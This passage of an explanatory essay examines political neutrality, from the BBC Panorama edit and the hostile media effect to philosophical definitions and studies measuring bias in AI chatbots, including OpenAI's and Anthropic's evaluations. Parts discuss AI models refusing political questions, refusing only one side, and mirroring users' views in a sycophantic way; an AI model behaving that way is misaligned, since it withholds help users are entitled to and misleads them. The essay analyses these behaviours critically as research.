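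Prescott did not make that allegation either. He told MPs two weeks later that he did not believe the BBC was institutionally biased, though he thought it had systemic trouble dealing with its mistakes. The memo is much better evidence of that trouble than of institutional bias, because a critic's list of failures cannot establish how common they are or whether they usually favour the same side. Prescott complained that *Panorama* had made no equally critical programme about Kamala Harris. That is the right kind of comparison, but a single pair of candidates is weak evidence about a whole broadcaster.

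Ofcom also concentrated on how the BBC responds to errors. It said that the BBC's leaders must "take a firmer grip", IBC reported. In Ofcom's figures from May 2025, 70% of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figures predate the BBC's admission of the error and would exclude people who had stopped watching because they distrusted the BBC.

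### The lawsuit and the Charter

Trump sued the BBC in Florida in December 2025 and is seeking $10 billion. On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the defamation claim to proceed, without ruling on its merits, and dismissed a second claim under a state law on unfair business practices (Associated Press, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026). The BBC denies defaming Trump. Kuntz has ordered Trump to give sworn evidence by 22 January if the case is to continue, and has called both sides to a hearing on 15 December to settle the details (Reed, *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*, 2026).

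The court will not settle whether the BBC is biased. As a public figure, Trump has to prove that the BBC made a false and damaging statement about him, and either knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A broadcaster could lose such a case over one programme even if it was otherwise fair, and could win despite slanted coverage if it got the facts right.

The government could change more through the BBC's Charter, which expires at the end of 2027. British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review* reports that more than 110,000 people and organisations responded to the government's consultation. Baroness Twycross (2026) told the House of Lords in May that the review was considering how the BBC handles complaints. In October a committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the BBC's board, according to UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). One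 such appointee, Sir Robbie Gibb, a former communications director for the Conservative prime minister Theresa May, sat on the standards committee that discussed the *Panorama* edit.

Ministers have not yet decided how to fund the BBC, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said on 30 November (Hibbs (2026), *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'*). Days later, a levy on every household was back under discussion, according to Timson (2026), in *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?*. Until they decide, the BBC has the same reason to avoid offending politicians that Robin described in 2014.

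### Do complaints from both sides prove balance?

Broadcasters accused of bias often reply that they must be about right because both sides complain. The BBC could make that argument about its coverage of transgender issues. In a report covering two weeks of January 2026, it listed complaints of both "anti-trans" and "pro-trans" bias, and it had upheld none of them.

The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied how such complaints arise in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). In September 1982, a Lebanese Christian militia had massacred civilians in two Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut, in an area that the Israeli army controlled. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre. Sixty-eight described themselves as pro-Israeli and 27 as pro-Arab, while the rest had mixed or neutral views. The students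 rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in favour of Israel).

The pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought that the same reports favoured the other side. Psychologists now call this the hostile media effect. From memory, pro-Arab students estimated that 42% of the references to Israel had been favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students estimated 16% and 57%. Partisans who knew more about the subject saw more bias.

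The researchers thought that partisans had also applied different standards of fairness. Someone who believes that the facts overwhelmingly support one side will see equal treatment as favouring the other. Jones made the same complaint about climate coverage, and he was right. The experiment therefore does not prove that people who see bias are imagining it. The researchers had no independent measure of how fair the reports were.

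It does undermine the broadcasters' defence. Suppose the networks had added several minutes of material sympathetic to Israel. The pro-Israeli students' average might have risen from 2.9 to 3.5, still on the hostile side of the midpoint, and the pro-Arab students would have been angrier. Both groups would still have complained, despite the change in coverage. A balanced broadcaster should therefore expect complaints from both sides, but a moderately slanted one would get them too.

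Counting which side complains more does not show which way a programme leans, because the totals depend on how many viewers each side has. If a programme has 900,000 viewers on the left and 100,000 on the right, and one in 10,000 from each group complains, it will receive 90 complaints from the left and 10 from the right. The totals also depend on whether a newspaper or campaign group has told people to write in. The BBC warns in its fortnightly reports that the number of complaints does not indicate how serious an issue is.

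A lack of complaints is no better as evidence of fairness. Shah told MPs that the BBC had not pursued the *Panorama* edit as a formal complaint partly because the programme had drawn little audience reaction. After the leak, more than 500 people complained about the same 12 seconds. Most viewers could not have noticed the cut without comparing the clip with a recording of the whole speech.

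## Whether neutrality is possible: an impossibility argument and a test of two-sided approval

Neither complaints nor a lack of them can show whether a speaker is neutral, so a developer needs another standard for its models. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be perfectly neutral, though developers can get closer to neutrality in several ways. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a standard that a model might meet. They call an answer neutral if people on opposing sides approve of it equally and their approval is as high as possible.

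### How Rawls and Raz defined neutrality

Both papers draw on an older debate about governments. The American philosopher John Rawls wrote that neutrality may mean the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's overall view of right, wrong and the good life, such as a religion. Rawls thought people in a free society would always hold conflicting but reasonable doctrines, a condition he called reasonable pluralism. He deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

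Rawls's definition of neutrality concerns what the state intends, so a new school system that unintentionally makes one religion less popular does not violate it. Defenders of neutrality generally do not require policies to have equal effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Patten notes in *Liberal Neutrality* that Rawls came to use the word "neutrality" reluctantly and applied the principle only to constitutional essentials.

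The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used a stricter definition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains that for Raz, people are neutral in a contest if they could affect it, help or hinder each side equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal. Someone who helps both sides equally by accident is neutral only in a secondary sense. Raz also argued against state neutrality. In *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, his former student Wall describes him as a liberal who believed that governments should actively promote good ways of life.

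Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". That seems right, since a newspaper that gives one candidate 55% of its election coverage is closer to equal treatment than one that gives 90%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality even if they cannot achieve it.

On Iwasa's reading, Raz himself thought that a state could not even approximate neutrality, because people can measure help and hindrance from different baselines and have no rational way to choose between them. Raz's example was Uruguay, which traded with neither side during a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. If Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both armies that only one of them lacked, staying out hurt that army when measured against what each army needed, even though it was neutral when measured against what Uruguay had been doing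 before the war.

Wojciech Sadurski, another legal philosopher, replied that the baseline should be what both sides could rationally expect. Neither country had counted on Uruguay's help, so by that standard Uruguay hindered neither. Iwasa objects that rational people can expect different things. Both have a point, and a developer could draw on both by stating its baseline in advance. A claim that a model is "more neutral than before" means little until the company says whether it is measuring against American or, say, Swedish opinion.

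These philosophers were also writing about states, which can coerce people, while Fisher and colleagues extend the principles to private developers. Patten thinks governments have a duty of fairness to be neutral that does not bind individuals in the same way, and a company might argue that it is like an individual in this respect. But developers who advertise their neutrality have promised it voluntarily, so it is reasonable to ask whether they can keep that promise.

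### Is there a neutral point?

Fisher and colleagues first claim that every response to a political topic takes some position. Moderate views are political views too, so a model does not become neutral by moving to the centre. Even a commitment to neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.

They are right about moderates. If a model recommends requiring photo identification at polling stations but issuing it free to everyone, the compromise disappoints both people who want no rule and people who think free cards would be too easy to obtain. But a model can also describe the competing positions without recommending any. Choosing which positions to describe is still a real problem, but a smaller one than choosing a winner.

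Iwasa makes a similar argument with arithmetic. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the state can supply 1 unit, which is 5 away from each. But if a third citizen wants 1 unit, that policy favours the third citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state could make the distances almost equal in proportion by supplying 1,000 units, but nobody wants that many. Iwasa concludes that the search for neutrality is hopeless. The example could also suggest that equal distance is the wrong goal, because people who ask for a neutral chatbot want it to serve both sides well, not just equally.

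Patten answers the point about values well. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, meaning that someone can adopt it for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway for the self-interested reason of pleasing Sweden, but it could still treat both countries alike. A developer could likewise stay neutral on photo identification because it respects its users' independence, or because it wants customers from both parties.

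Neutrality among all values is therefore impossible, but the companies do not promise it. OpenAI's rules require its models to say that slavery is wrong. Patten would allow this kind of exception, since he bases neutrality on freedom and excludes views that deny that freedom to others. He also thinks that weightier considerations can override neutrality, even though the reasons for it are strong.

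### Does silence favour the stronger side?

A model might try to avoid taking sides by saying nothing. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction favours whoever is already stronger. They cite Iwasa's article, which discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children each ask their father to support them in a dispute. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win.

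Raz, however, thought the father was neutral but that his neutrality was unfair to the younger child. On that view, the example shows that neutrality can be the wrong goal, but it does not show that silence can never be neutral.

For chatbots, the practical worry is the same whichever word one prefers. If a state already requires photo identification, opponents have to change people's minds, while supporters only need things to stay as they are, so a model that refuses to discuss the rule probably hurts the opponents more. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports a related concern from Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, that even carefully neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. This is a good argument against treating refusal as a safe default, but a weaker one against an answer that explains both cases, because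 that answer at least tells readers why someone might want to change the law.

### Can anyone check?

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, whether neutrality depends on intentions, which outsiders cannot see, or on consequences, which are too uncertain.

They are right about intentions, but they overstate the difficulty with consequences. Their own paper cites experiments in which politically biased models changed users' opinions. Researchers who can detect such a change can also estimate its size, at least for the people and questions they tested. The larger problem is that, as Stray and colleagues point out, a model designed never to change anyone's mind would have to hide the most persuasive facts.

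Neither difficulty applies to neutrality of treatment, which Patten developed because he was dissatisfied with the alternatives. Suppose legislators establish an official church because they expect it to make the government look more legitimate, without believing its religion is true. Their intention is neutral between religions, yet the policy plainly favours one. Patten therefore judges the policy itself by whether it accommodates rival ways of life equally. Outsiders can examine a chatbot in the same way with paired prompts, which differ only in the political side they take.

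### Training and chance

The rest of the argument is the technical claim that developers cannot remove every political influence that comes from training text and human raters. But Fisher and colleagues call complete removal an "unsolved research challenge" and acknowledge that existing methods have reduced particular biases. That makes perfect neutrality unattainable for now, a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

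Models also generate text partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, and 3 answers lean left and 3 lean right. Its developer could truthfully say that fewer than one answer in ten leans and that the model leans about equally often in each direction, but not that it never leans.

Chance and imperfect training therefore rule out only perfect neutrality, and hidden intentions mainly undermine claims about intentions. The problem of baselines is more serious, because a developer that will not say whose opinions define the sides cannot show that its model is even roughly neutral between them.

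### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a model's behaviour as a whole, and one to all the models on the market.

| Level | Technique | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help, and refusing only one side's questions creates a bias |
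| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering the question | Users may be confused or frustrated, and the chosen fact may look like an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, answers grow long, and weak views may look strong |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model may take a side but labels its bias | A labelled bias can still influence readers |
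| Model | Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently, whoever asks and whichever side a topic concerns | Users cannot get an answer suited to them, and everyone may get the same slanted one |
| Model | Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's own leaning | Users see fewer opposing views and become surer of their own |
| Model | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings and their likely sources | Disclosure does not remove the leanings |
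| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users may face contradictory or unsafe answers, and must know how each model leans |

The paper rates each technique for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest and falls short only on user control.

Some of the techniques contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that model M should give roughly the same answer to question x whether it has information K or L about the user. Reflective neutrality requires the answer to change with that information. Two companies could therefore advertise "neutral" chatbots that behave in opposite ways.

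Reflective neutrality is named after therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back without judging them. It is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, and calling it neutrality uses the word loosely.

Neutrality through diversity resembles the Ofcom chairman's suggestion that someone start a left-wing GB News. The formal definition requires the variance of the models' answers to exceed some threshold. But variance measures how spread out the answers are, not whether they are politically balanced, so ten models ranging from the centre to the far left could meet the threshold even if none were conservative.

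For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on economic and social questions separately for each country. They also warn that a government that controlled the label could require companies to report how strongly their models supported the current leader.

A developer could use different techniques for different questions, such as answering "Where can I vote?" directly but presenting several views on gun control. When Fisher and colleagues tested this approach, they included 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%.

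These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and agreement was only 75% when two people checked a small sample. The models are also long out of date. Still, the results show how a habit of giving both sides can create false balance when it spreads to questions where the researchers saw only one side.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues begin with the purpose of neutrality. They draw on the study of conflict and mediation, where neutrality helps a mediator keep the trust of both sides. They accept that some people may want a chatbot that campaigns for a cause, but they claim that society also needs some widely used models that people on opposing sides can trust.

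Their definition uses approval scores from two groups that disagree about an issue. For a question x and a possible answer y, s₁(x, y) is the first group's average approval and s₂(x, y) is the second's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers are worse than others for everybody, and the definition discards them first. Those that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). An answer is on the frontier if no alternative scores higher with one group and at least as high with the other. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores:

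$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} \left| s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y) \right|$$

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. The example below illustrates it with four answers about photo identification and invented scores.

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for the rule | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Yes |
| A speech against the rule | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.36 | Yes |
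| Both cases in equal detail | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Yes |
| A refusal to discuss it | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is off the frontier because both groups prefer every other answer to it. It fails for the same reason as Iwasa's 1,000 units. Each speech is on the frontier because its own side prefers it to every other answer. The two-sided answer has the smallest gap of the three remaining answers, so it counts as neutral.

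Suppose someone writes a fifth answer that scores 0.69 with supporters and 0.75 with opponents. Both groups prefer it to the two-sided answer, so the two-sided answer is no longer on the frontier. The new answer becomes the neutral one, even though its gap is 0.06 and the two-sided answer's is 0.02. Under this definition, approval takes priority over equality, and an answer can stop being neutral because someone writes one that both groups prefer.

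This awkwardness arises because researchers can score only the answers they have. If small changes of wording could adjust each group's approval by any amount, however small, and some answers favoured one side and some the other, exactly one answer on the frontier would have equal scores from both groups. That answer would be the most balanced whether imbalance was measured as a difference or as a ratio.

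Stray and colleagues defend equal approval with another of Rawls's ideas, the veil of ignorance. Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society, so they could not tailor the principles to suit themselves. Someone who did not know whether they would support or oppose the photo rule would have good reason to want a chatbot that both sides found equally acceptable.

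The definition does not solve Raz's problem of baselines, but it makes the choice of baseline explicit. It defines help to each side as approval from that side, and the researchers say whose approval they count. A critic can then object to that choice instead of guessing what the developer meant.

### Testing the definition on 20 American issues

To see whether any answers met the standard, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each, they adapted a question from established opinion surveys to sort people into two sides. They then collected ten questions per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") to strongly loaded towards either side. A more hostile one was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

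Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five came from models responding in their usual way: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three: an argument for each side and a balanced answer combining the two. The balanced answer gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended by describing the trade-offs. Half the balanced answers on each issue put the supporters' side first.

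Each of the 7,434 participants stated their views on four issues and read one answer about each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "I can trust this AI", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "neither" to 0.5 and "strongly agree" to 1. These are the average approval scores, grouped by whether participants took the more conservative or the more liberal side of each issue.

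| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers had a gap of only 0.01. They were on the Pareto frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and were the most neutral of the eight for 12. People on both sides were moderately content with them. A score of 0.68 means that the average rating fell between "neither" and "agree", somewhat closer to "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

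The usual answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased liberals more than conservatives. The balanced answers pleased liberals only slightly more, so most of the difference probably came from the content of the usual answers rather than from liberals liking AI better in general.

GPT's results also weaken the technical part of the impossibility argument. Its usual answers had the largest gap of the five, 0.12, yet the same model wrote the balanced answers, which both sides rated almost equally. Whatever slant it acquired in training did not prevent this. However, it needed detailed instructions and two arguments prepared in advance on a known issue, while a model in everyday use has to identify the sides of a question itself.

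A small average gap can hide leanings on individual issues, as Grok's results show. Grok pleased liberals more on some issues, such as abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy. These leanings cancelled out across the 20 issues, so its overall scores from the two sides were almost equal. Grok was on the frontier for only one issue, so on nearly all of them another answer would have suited one side better without displeasing the other.

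### The price of balance

Fisher and colleagues list users' preference for models that agree with them as one reason neutrality may be undesirable. If that preference is strong, a balanced chatbot could lose customers to partisan ones. Stray and colleagues could estimate its strength by comparing balanced answers with answers that argued the participant's own side. Approval of the balanced answers was about 0.06 lower in each group, a drop of less than 10%, and fairness ratings were at most 2% lower.

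The loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. After reading a balanced answer, one wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Equal approval will be hardest to achieve on issues where people feel this way, and a partisan competitor would have the most to offer on those same issues.

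Answers to politically charged prompts also received significantly lower ratings than answers to neutral prompts, especially when the models responded as they normally do. A developer that tested its model only on calm, survey-style questions would therefore get misleadingly high ratings.

The trade-off might also differ in real use. Participants judged an answer to a stranger's question once, for a small payment. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day about their own concerns may come to value agreement more than these participants did, or may tire of it.

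### Measuring perceived slant

In 2025, Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, had already asked ordinary readers to judge models' political bias. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared the answers head to head and judged their partisan slant, producing 180,126 evaluations.

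Harrison reports that participants thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba said the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance, and did not mention deterrence or victims' families. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies.

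The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence because Democrats said that the models slanted towards their own party. If the hostile media effect were the whole explanation, they should have said that the models leaned right.

The two studies' results are consistent for OpenAI, whose models had the strongest perceived slant in 2025 and the largest approval gap in 2026, but they differ for Grok. Participants in 2025 rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, while Grok's average gap in 2026 was close to zero. xAI released new versions between the studies, and the studies measured different things, so the results don't show how much Grok itself changed.

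The choice of measure matters most for uninformative answers. A refusal may not appear to favour either party, and would then do well on a test of perceived slant. It would do badly on a test of approval, because it helps nobody. But people can also dislike an answer for non-political reasons, such as vague language, and this lowers its approval score. The two measures together are more informative than either alone.

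Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers seemed less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and users were more inclined to trust them. This fits the later finding about GPT's balanced answers. Training evidently does not make all of the slant in a model's usual answers permanent, since a short instruction can reduce it.

### Approval is not truth

Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions about values. They asked whether the government should tax carbon emissions, but not whether the climate is changing. An approval test would be dangerous on the second question. If many people deny the evidence, a model would have to understate it to win their approval, repeating the BBC's mistake with Lord Lawson.

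The two kinds of question are hard to separate. If voter impersonation is rare and most supporters of the photo ID rule believe otherwise, including that fact in an answer could lose their approval. The model would then look more neutral if it left the fact out.

Stray and colleagues expect two-sided approval to encourage accuracy, because each side will object when an answer makes a misleading case for the other. This is plausible when opponents know the facts well enough to spot the error, but it doesn't protect against mistakes that both sides share. An answer that repeated the World Health Organization's early mistake about how Covid-19 spreads might have pleased nearly everyone. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their expectation still needs testing. Hall concedes the same about perceived slant, and says that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh it.

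### Whose approval counts?

Someone also has to decide which sides an issue has. Stray and colleagues chose two for each issue by hand, but many disputes have more. For example, some people support a photo identification requirement only if the cards are free. For future work, Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical method that would find the sides in opinion data. If it looked for four sides among 1,000 people, it would guarantee representation to any group of at least 250 with sufficiently similar views.

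Unlike OpenAI's standard, this method counts people and ignores the evidence for their views. A pure headcount would therefore treat a popular but false view as a side, and might exclude a correct view that few people hold. The researchers would make exceptions for extreme cases such as incitement to violence, so someone would still have to use judgement.

Once the sides are chosen, each has equal weight, however many people belong to it. If 90% of the public took one side and 10% the other, the model would have to please both groups equally. Stray and colleagues think this protects minorities, who often have less power. They concede that other kinds of balance are possible, such as approval in proportion to each side's numbers. Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the inequality, much as the father's neutrality helped his older child. Stray and colleagues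 reply that people also disagree about which side is more powerful. That is often true, but it doesn't address cases where the imbalance is obvious.

The researchers recruited the participants, all Americans, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, and had to raise the payment to find enough conservatives. The sample was younger and more female than the US population, but had a similar racial makeup. It is adequate for comparing answers to questions about American politics, but it cannot show what would count as neutral in Sweden or India. Researchers in other countries could reuse the method more easily than the results, because they could choose their own issues and sides.

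Approval in an anonymous test also might not last once people knew who had made the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six language models after reading a web page that described it accurately, exaggerated its abilities or played them down. The description still affected their ratings after they had used the model. The study was not about politics, but a conservative who distrusts OpenAI, or a liberal who distrusts Musk, may well rate the same balanced answer lower when the company's name is on it.

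## How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each give their models a fixed set of political prompts and use another language model, called a grader, to score the replies, rather than asking the public to approve them. OpenAI's grader checks one answer at a time for signs of bias. Anthropic's grader compares how the model answers two opposing requests.

### OpenAI's five angles and five kinds of bias

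OpenAI published its testing method in October 2025. It chose 100 topics, some from the platforms of the major US parties and others from cultural debates, such as those over parenting and gender roles. It wrote five questions on each topic. One is neutral, one leans mildly left, one leans mildly right, and the other two are emotionally charged, one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

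OpenAI also created a reference answer to each question to show the objectivity that its Model Spec requires. It then looked for recurring faults in its models' answers and settled on five, which it calls axes. The table illustrates them with invented answers about photo identification at polling stations.

| Axis | What the grader penalises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts | Putting the user's phrase "election security" in scare quotes |
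| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's political stance | Telling an angry opponent of the rule that it is "a blatant assault on democracy" |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think this law is wrong" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one legitimate view when the user did not ask for one side only | Four paragraphs on citizens without documents and one line on public confidence |
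| Political refusal | Declining a political question without a good reason | "I can't discuss voting laws" |

GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, graded the answers. For each one, it listed the problems on every axis, scored each axis, and gave a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The standard is strict enough that even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero.

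A reader could follow the same steps by writing new questions from the five angles and turning the five definitions into instructions for a grader. Their scores would not be comparable with OpenAI's because the company published only ten of its prompts and a simplified version of its grading instructions.

### What OpenAI found

The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than those of their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3. The older models' worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Each score is an average, so it doesn't show what share of answers were biased. A score of 0.1 could come from slight faults in most answers or serious faults in a few. OpenAI describes the bias as infrequent and mild. All these models are now more than a year old.

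The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed "moderate bias" on charged ones. They usually erred by voicing opinions, covering one side more fully, or escalating. They seldom refused or dismissed the user.

Charged liberal questions made the models' answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. Since the models rarely dismissed anyone, they probably joined in with angry liberals more often than with angry conservatives. But OpenAI's charged liberal and conservative questions aren't equivalent, so some of the difference in the answers may come from the questions. On family life, the liberal question accuses conservatives of stripping women of their rights, while the conservative one asks why young women have been "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse.

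The overall score also doesn't show which way a model leans. OpenAI's scoring penalises volunteered conservative and liberal opinions in the same way, so the average is not evidence for or against the common charge that ChatGPT leans left.

### Fewer than one answer in 10,000

OpenAI separately applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. The estimate covers answers on every topic, including recipes and computer code, so it depends heavily on how often people discuss politics.

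Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude, and elections or voting in 0.51%. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's answers were political and 0.01% of all its answers were biased, about one political answer in 575 would be biased. If only 0.5% were political, it would be one in 50.

The share of conversations that are political also changes, and it reached about 10% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A model's overall rate of bias could therefore rise by 75% during a campaign even if its political answers stayed the same.

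The estimate also depends on the cut-off OpenAI used to decide which answers show "signs" of bias. If even its reference answers score above zero, OpenAI must have set the cut-off somewhere above that, but it does not say where. Nobody else can repeat the measurement, because only OpenAI has the conversations. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 answers with signs of bias in every billion.

The figure is still useful for estimating how often an ordinary user will run into political bias, which is probably not often. But it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in political conversations, and OpenAI's results on the 500 test questions are better evidence of that.

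### How Anthropic grades a pair

Anthropic published its test in November 2025. The test has 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task. The model's tasks include writing persuasive essays, writing funny stories that make a political point, assessing evidence, and giving its own opinion.

eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article about the test, illustrates it with a pair about the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that President Obama signed in 2010. One prompt asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens it. The tester sends them separately, so the model writes each answer without seeing the other.

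The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the public repository that accompanies the test, lists the grading criteria, which are evidence and persuasiveness for arguments like these, originality and craft for stories, and coverage, clarity and accuracy for explanations.

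A language model chooses its next word by assigning a probability to each candidate, and Anthropic uses the probability that the grader assigns to "C". Suppose the grader assigns 0.28 to A, 0.10 to B and 0.62 to C. The pair counts as even-handed because the probability of C is above 0.5. If the second answer had been a few bullet points, that probability might have fallen to 0.2 and the pair would have failed. A model's even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

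The grader also rates each answer separately on two scales from 1 to 5. One measures opposing perspectives, from a confident argument without caveats (1) to an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find (5). Anthropic adds the probabilities of a 4 and a 5 for each answer, then averages the two sums. If the sums are 0.7 for the first healthcare answer and 0.4 for the second, the average is 0.55, and the pair counts as acknowledging the other side. The scale for refusals works the same way.

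As the repository describes it, this averaging can hide a refusal to help one side. If the refusal probability were 0.96 for one side and 0.02 for the other, the average would be 0.49, and the pair would not count as a refusal. The even-handedness verdict should catch such a case, which is a good reason to treat that verdict as the main result.

Anthropic's headline even-handedness scores measure how often a model treats the two sides unequally, but not which side it favors. A model that scores 95% has failed about 68 of the 1,350 pairs, and its score would be the same whether it gave the liberal side better help in all 68 or in half of them. Anyone who reruns the test can check which side was favored by counting the A and B verdicts.

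### The first scores

Anthropic tested six models, including two of its own.

| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Claude.ai's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Claude.ai's |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Meta's |

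Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. This is sensible because, with 1,350 pairs, a score near 95% could shift by about one percentage point either way by chance alone. The real margin of error is probably wider, since several pairs share a topic and a model that mishandles one may well mishandle the others.

The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, and GPT-5 with no system prompt. It used other companies' system prompts where they were public, and it warns that such prompts can change the results noticeably. The test therefore compared a model plus a prompt with a model alone, and it may understate how even-handed GPT-5 was in ChatGPT. However, Gemini came first without a system prompt, so a model can score well without one.

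Opus 4.1 scored 46% on opposing perspectives, Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. Anthropic counts a higher score as better, but that is debatable. Someone who asks for a speech against the Affordable Care Act may not want it to concede the law's merits, and an answer with the top score would make a poor speech. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, followed by Opus 4.1 at 5% and Sonnet 4.5 at 3%. Grok 4 almost never refused.

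### Training and instructions for balance

One of the two ways Anthropic tries to produce even-handed answers is character training, which is based on the company's written list of traits. One trait is to explain different perspectives "with nuance" instead of defending only liberal or only conservative positions. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. A third is to inform people without pushing them to change their minds.

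That last trait is hard to maintain because accurate figures can change a user's mind even when the model isn't trying to persuade. Anthropic says Claude should present objective data without suggesting that the user ought to think differently. This protects factual accuracy, but it leaves the model to judge when a correction becomes persuasion.

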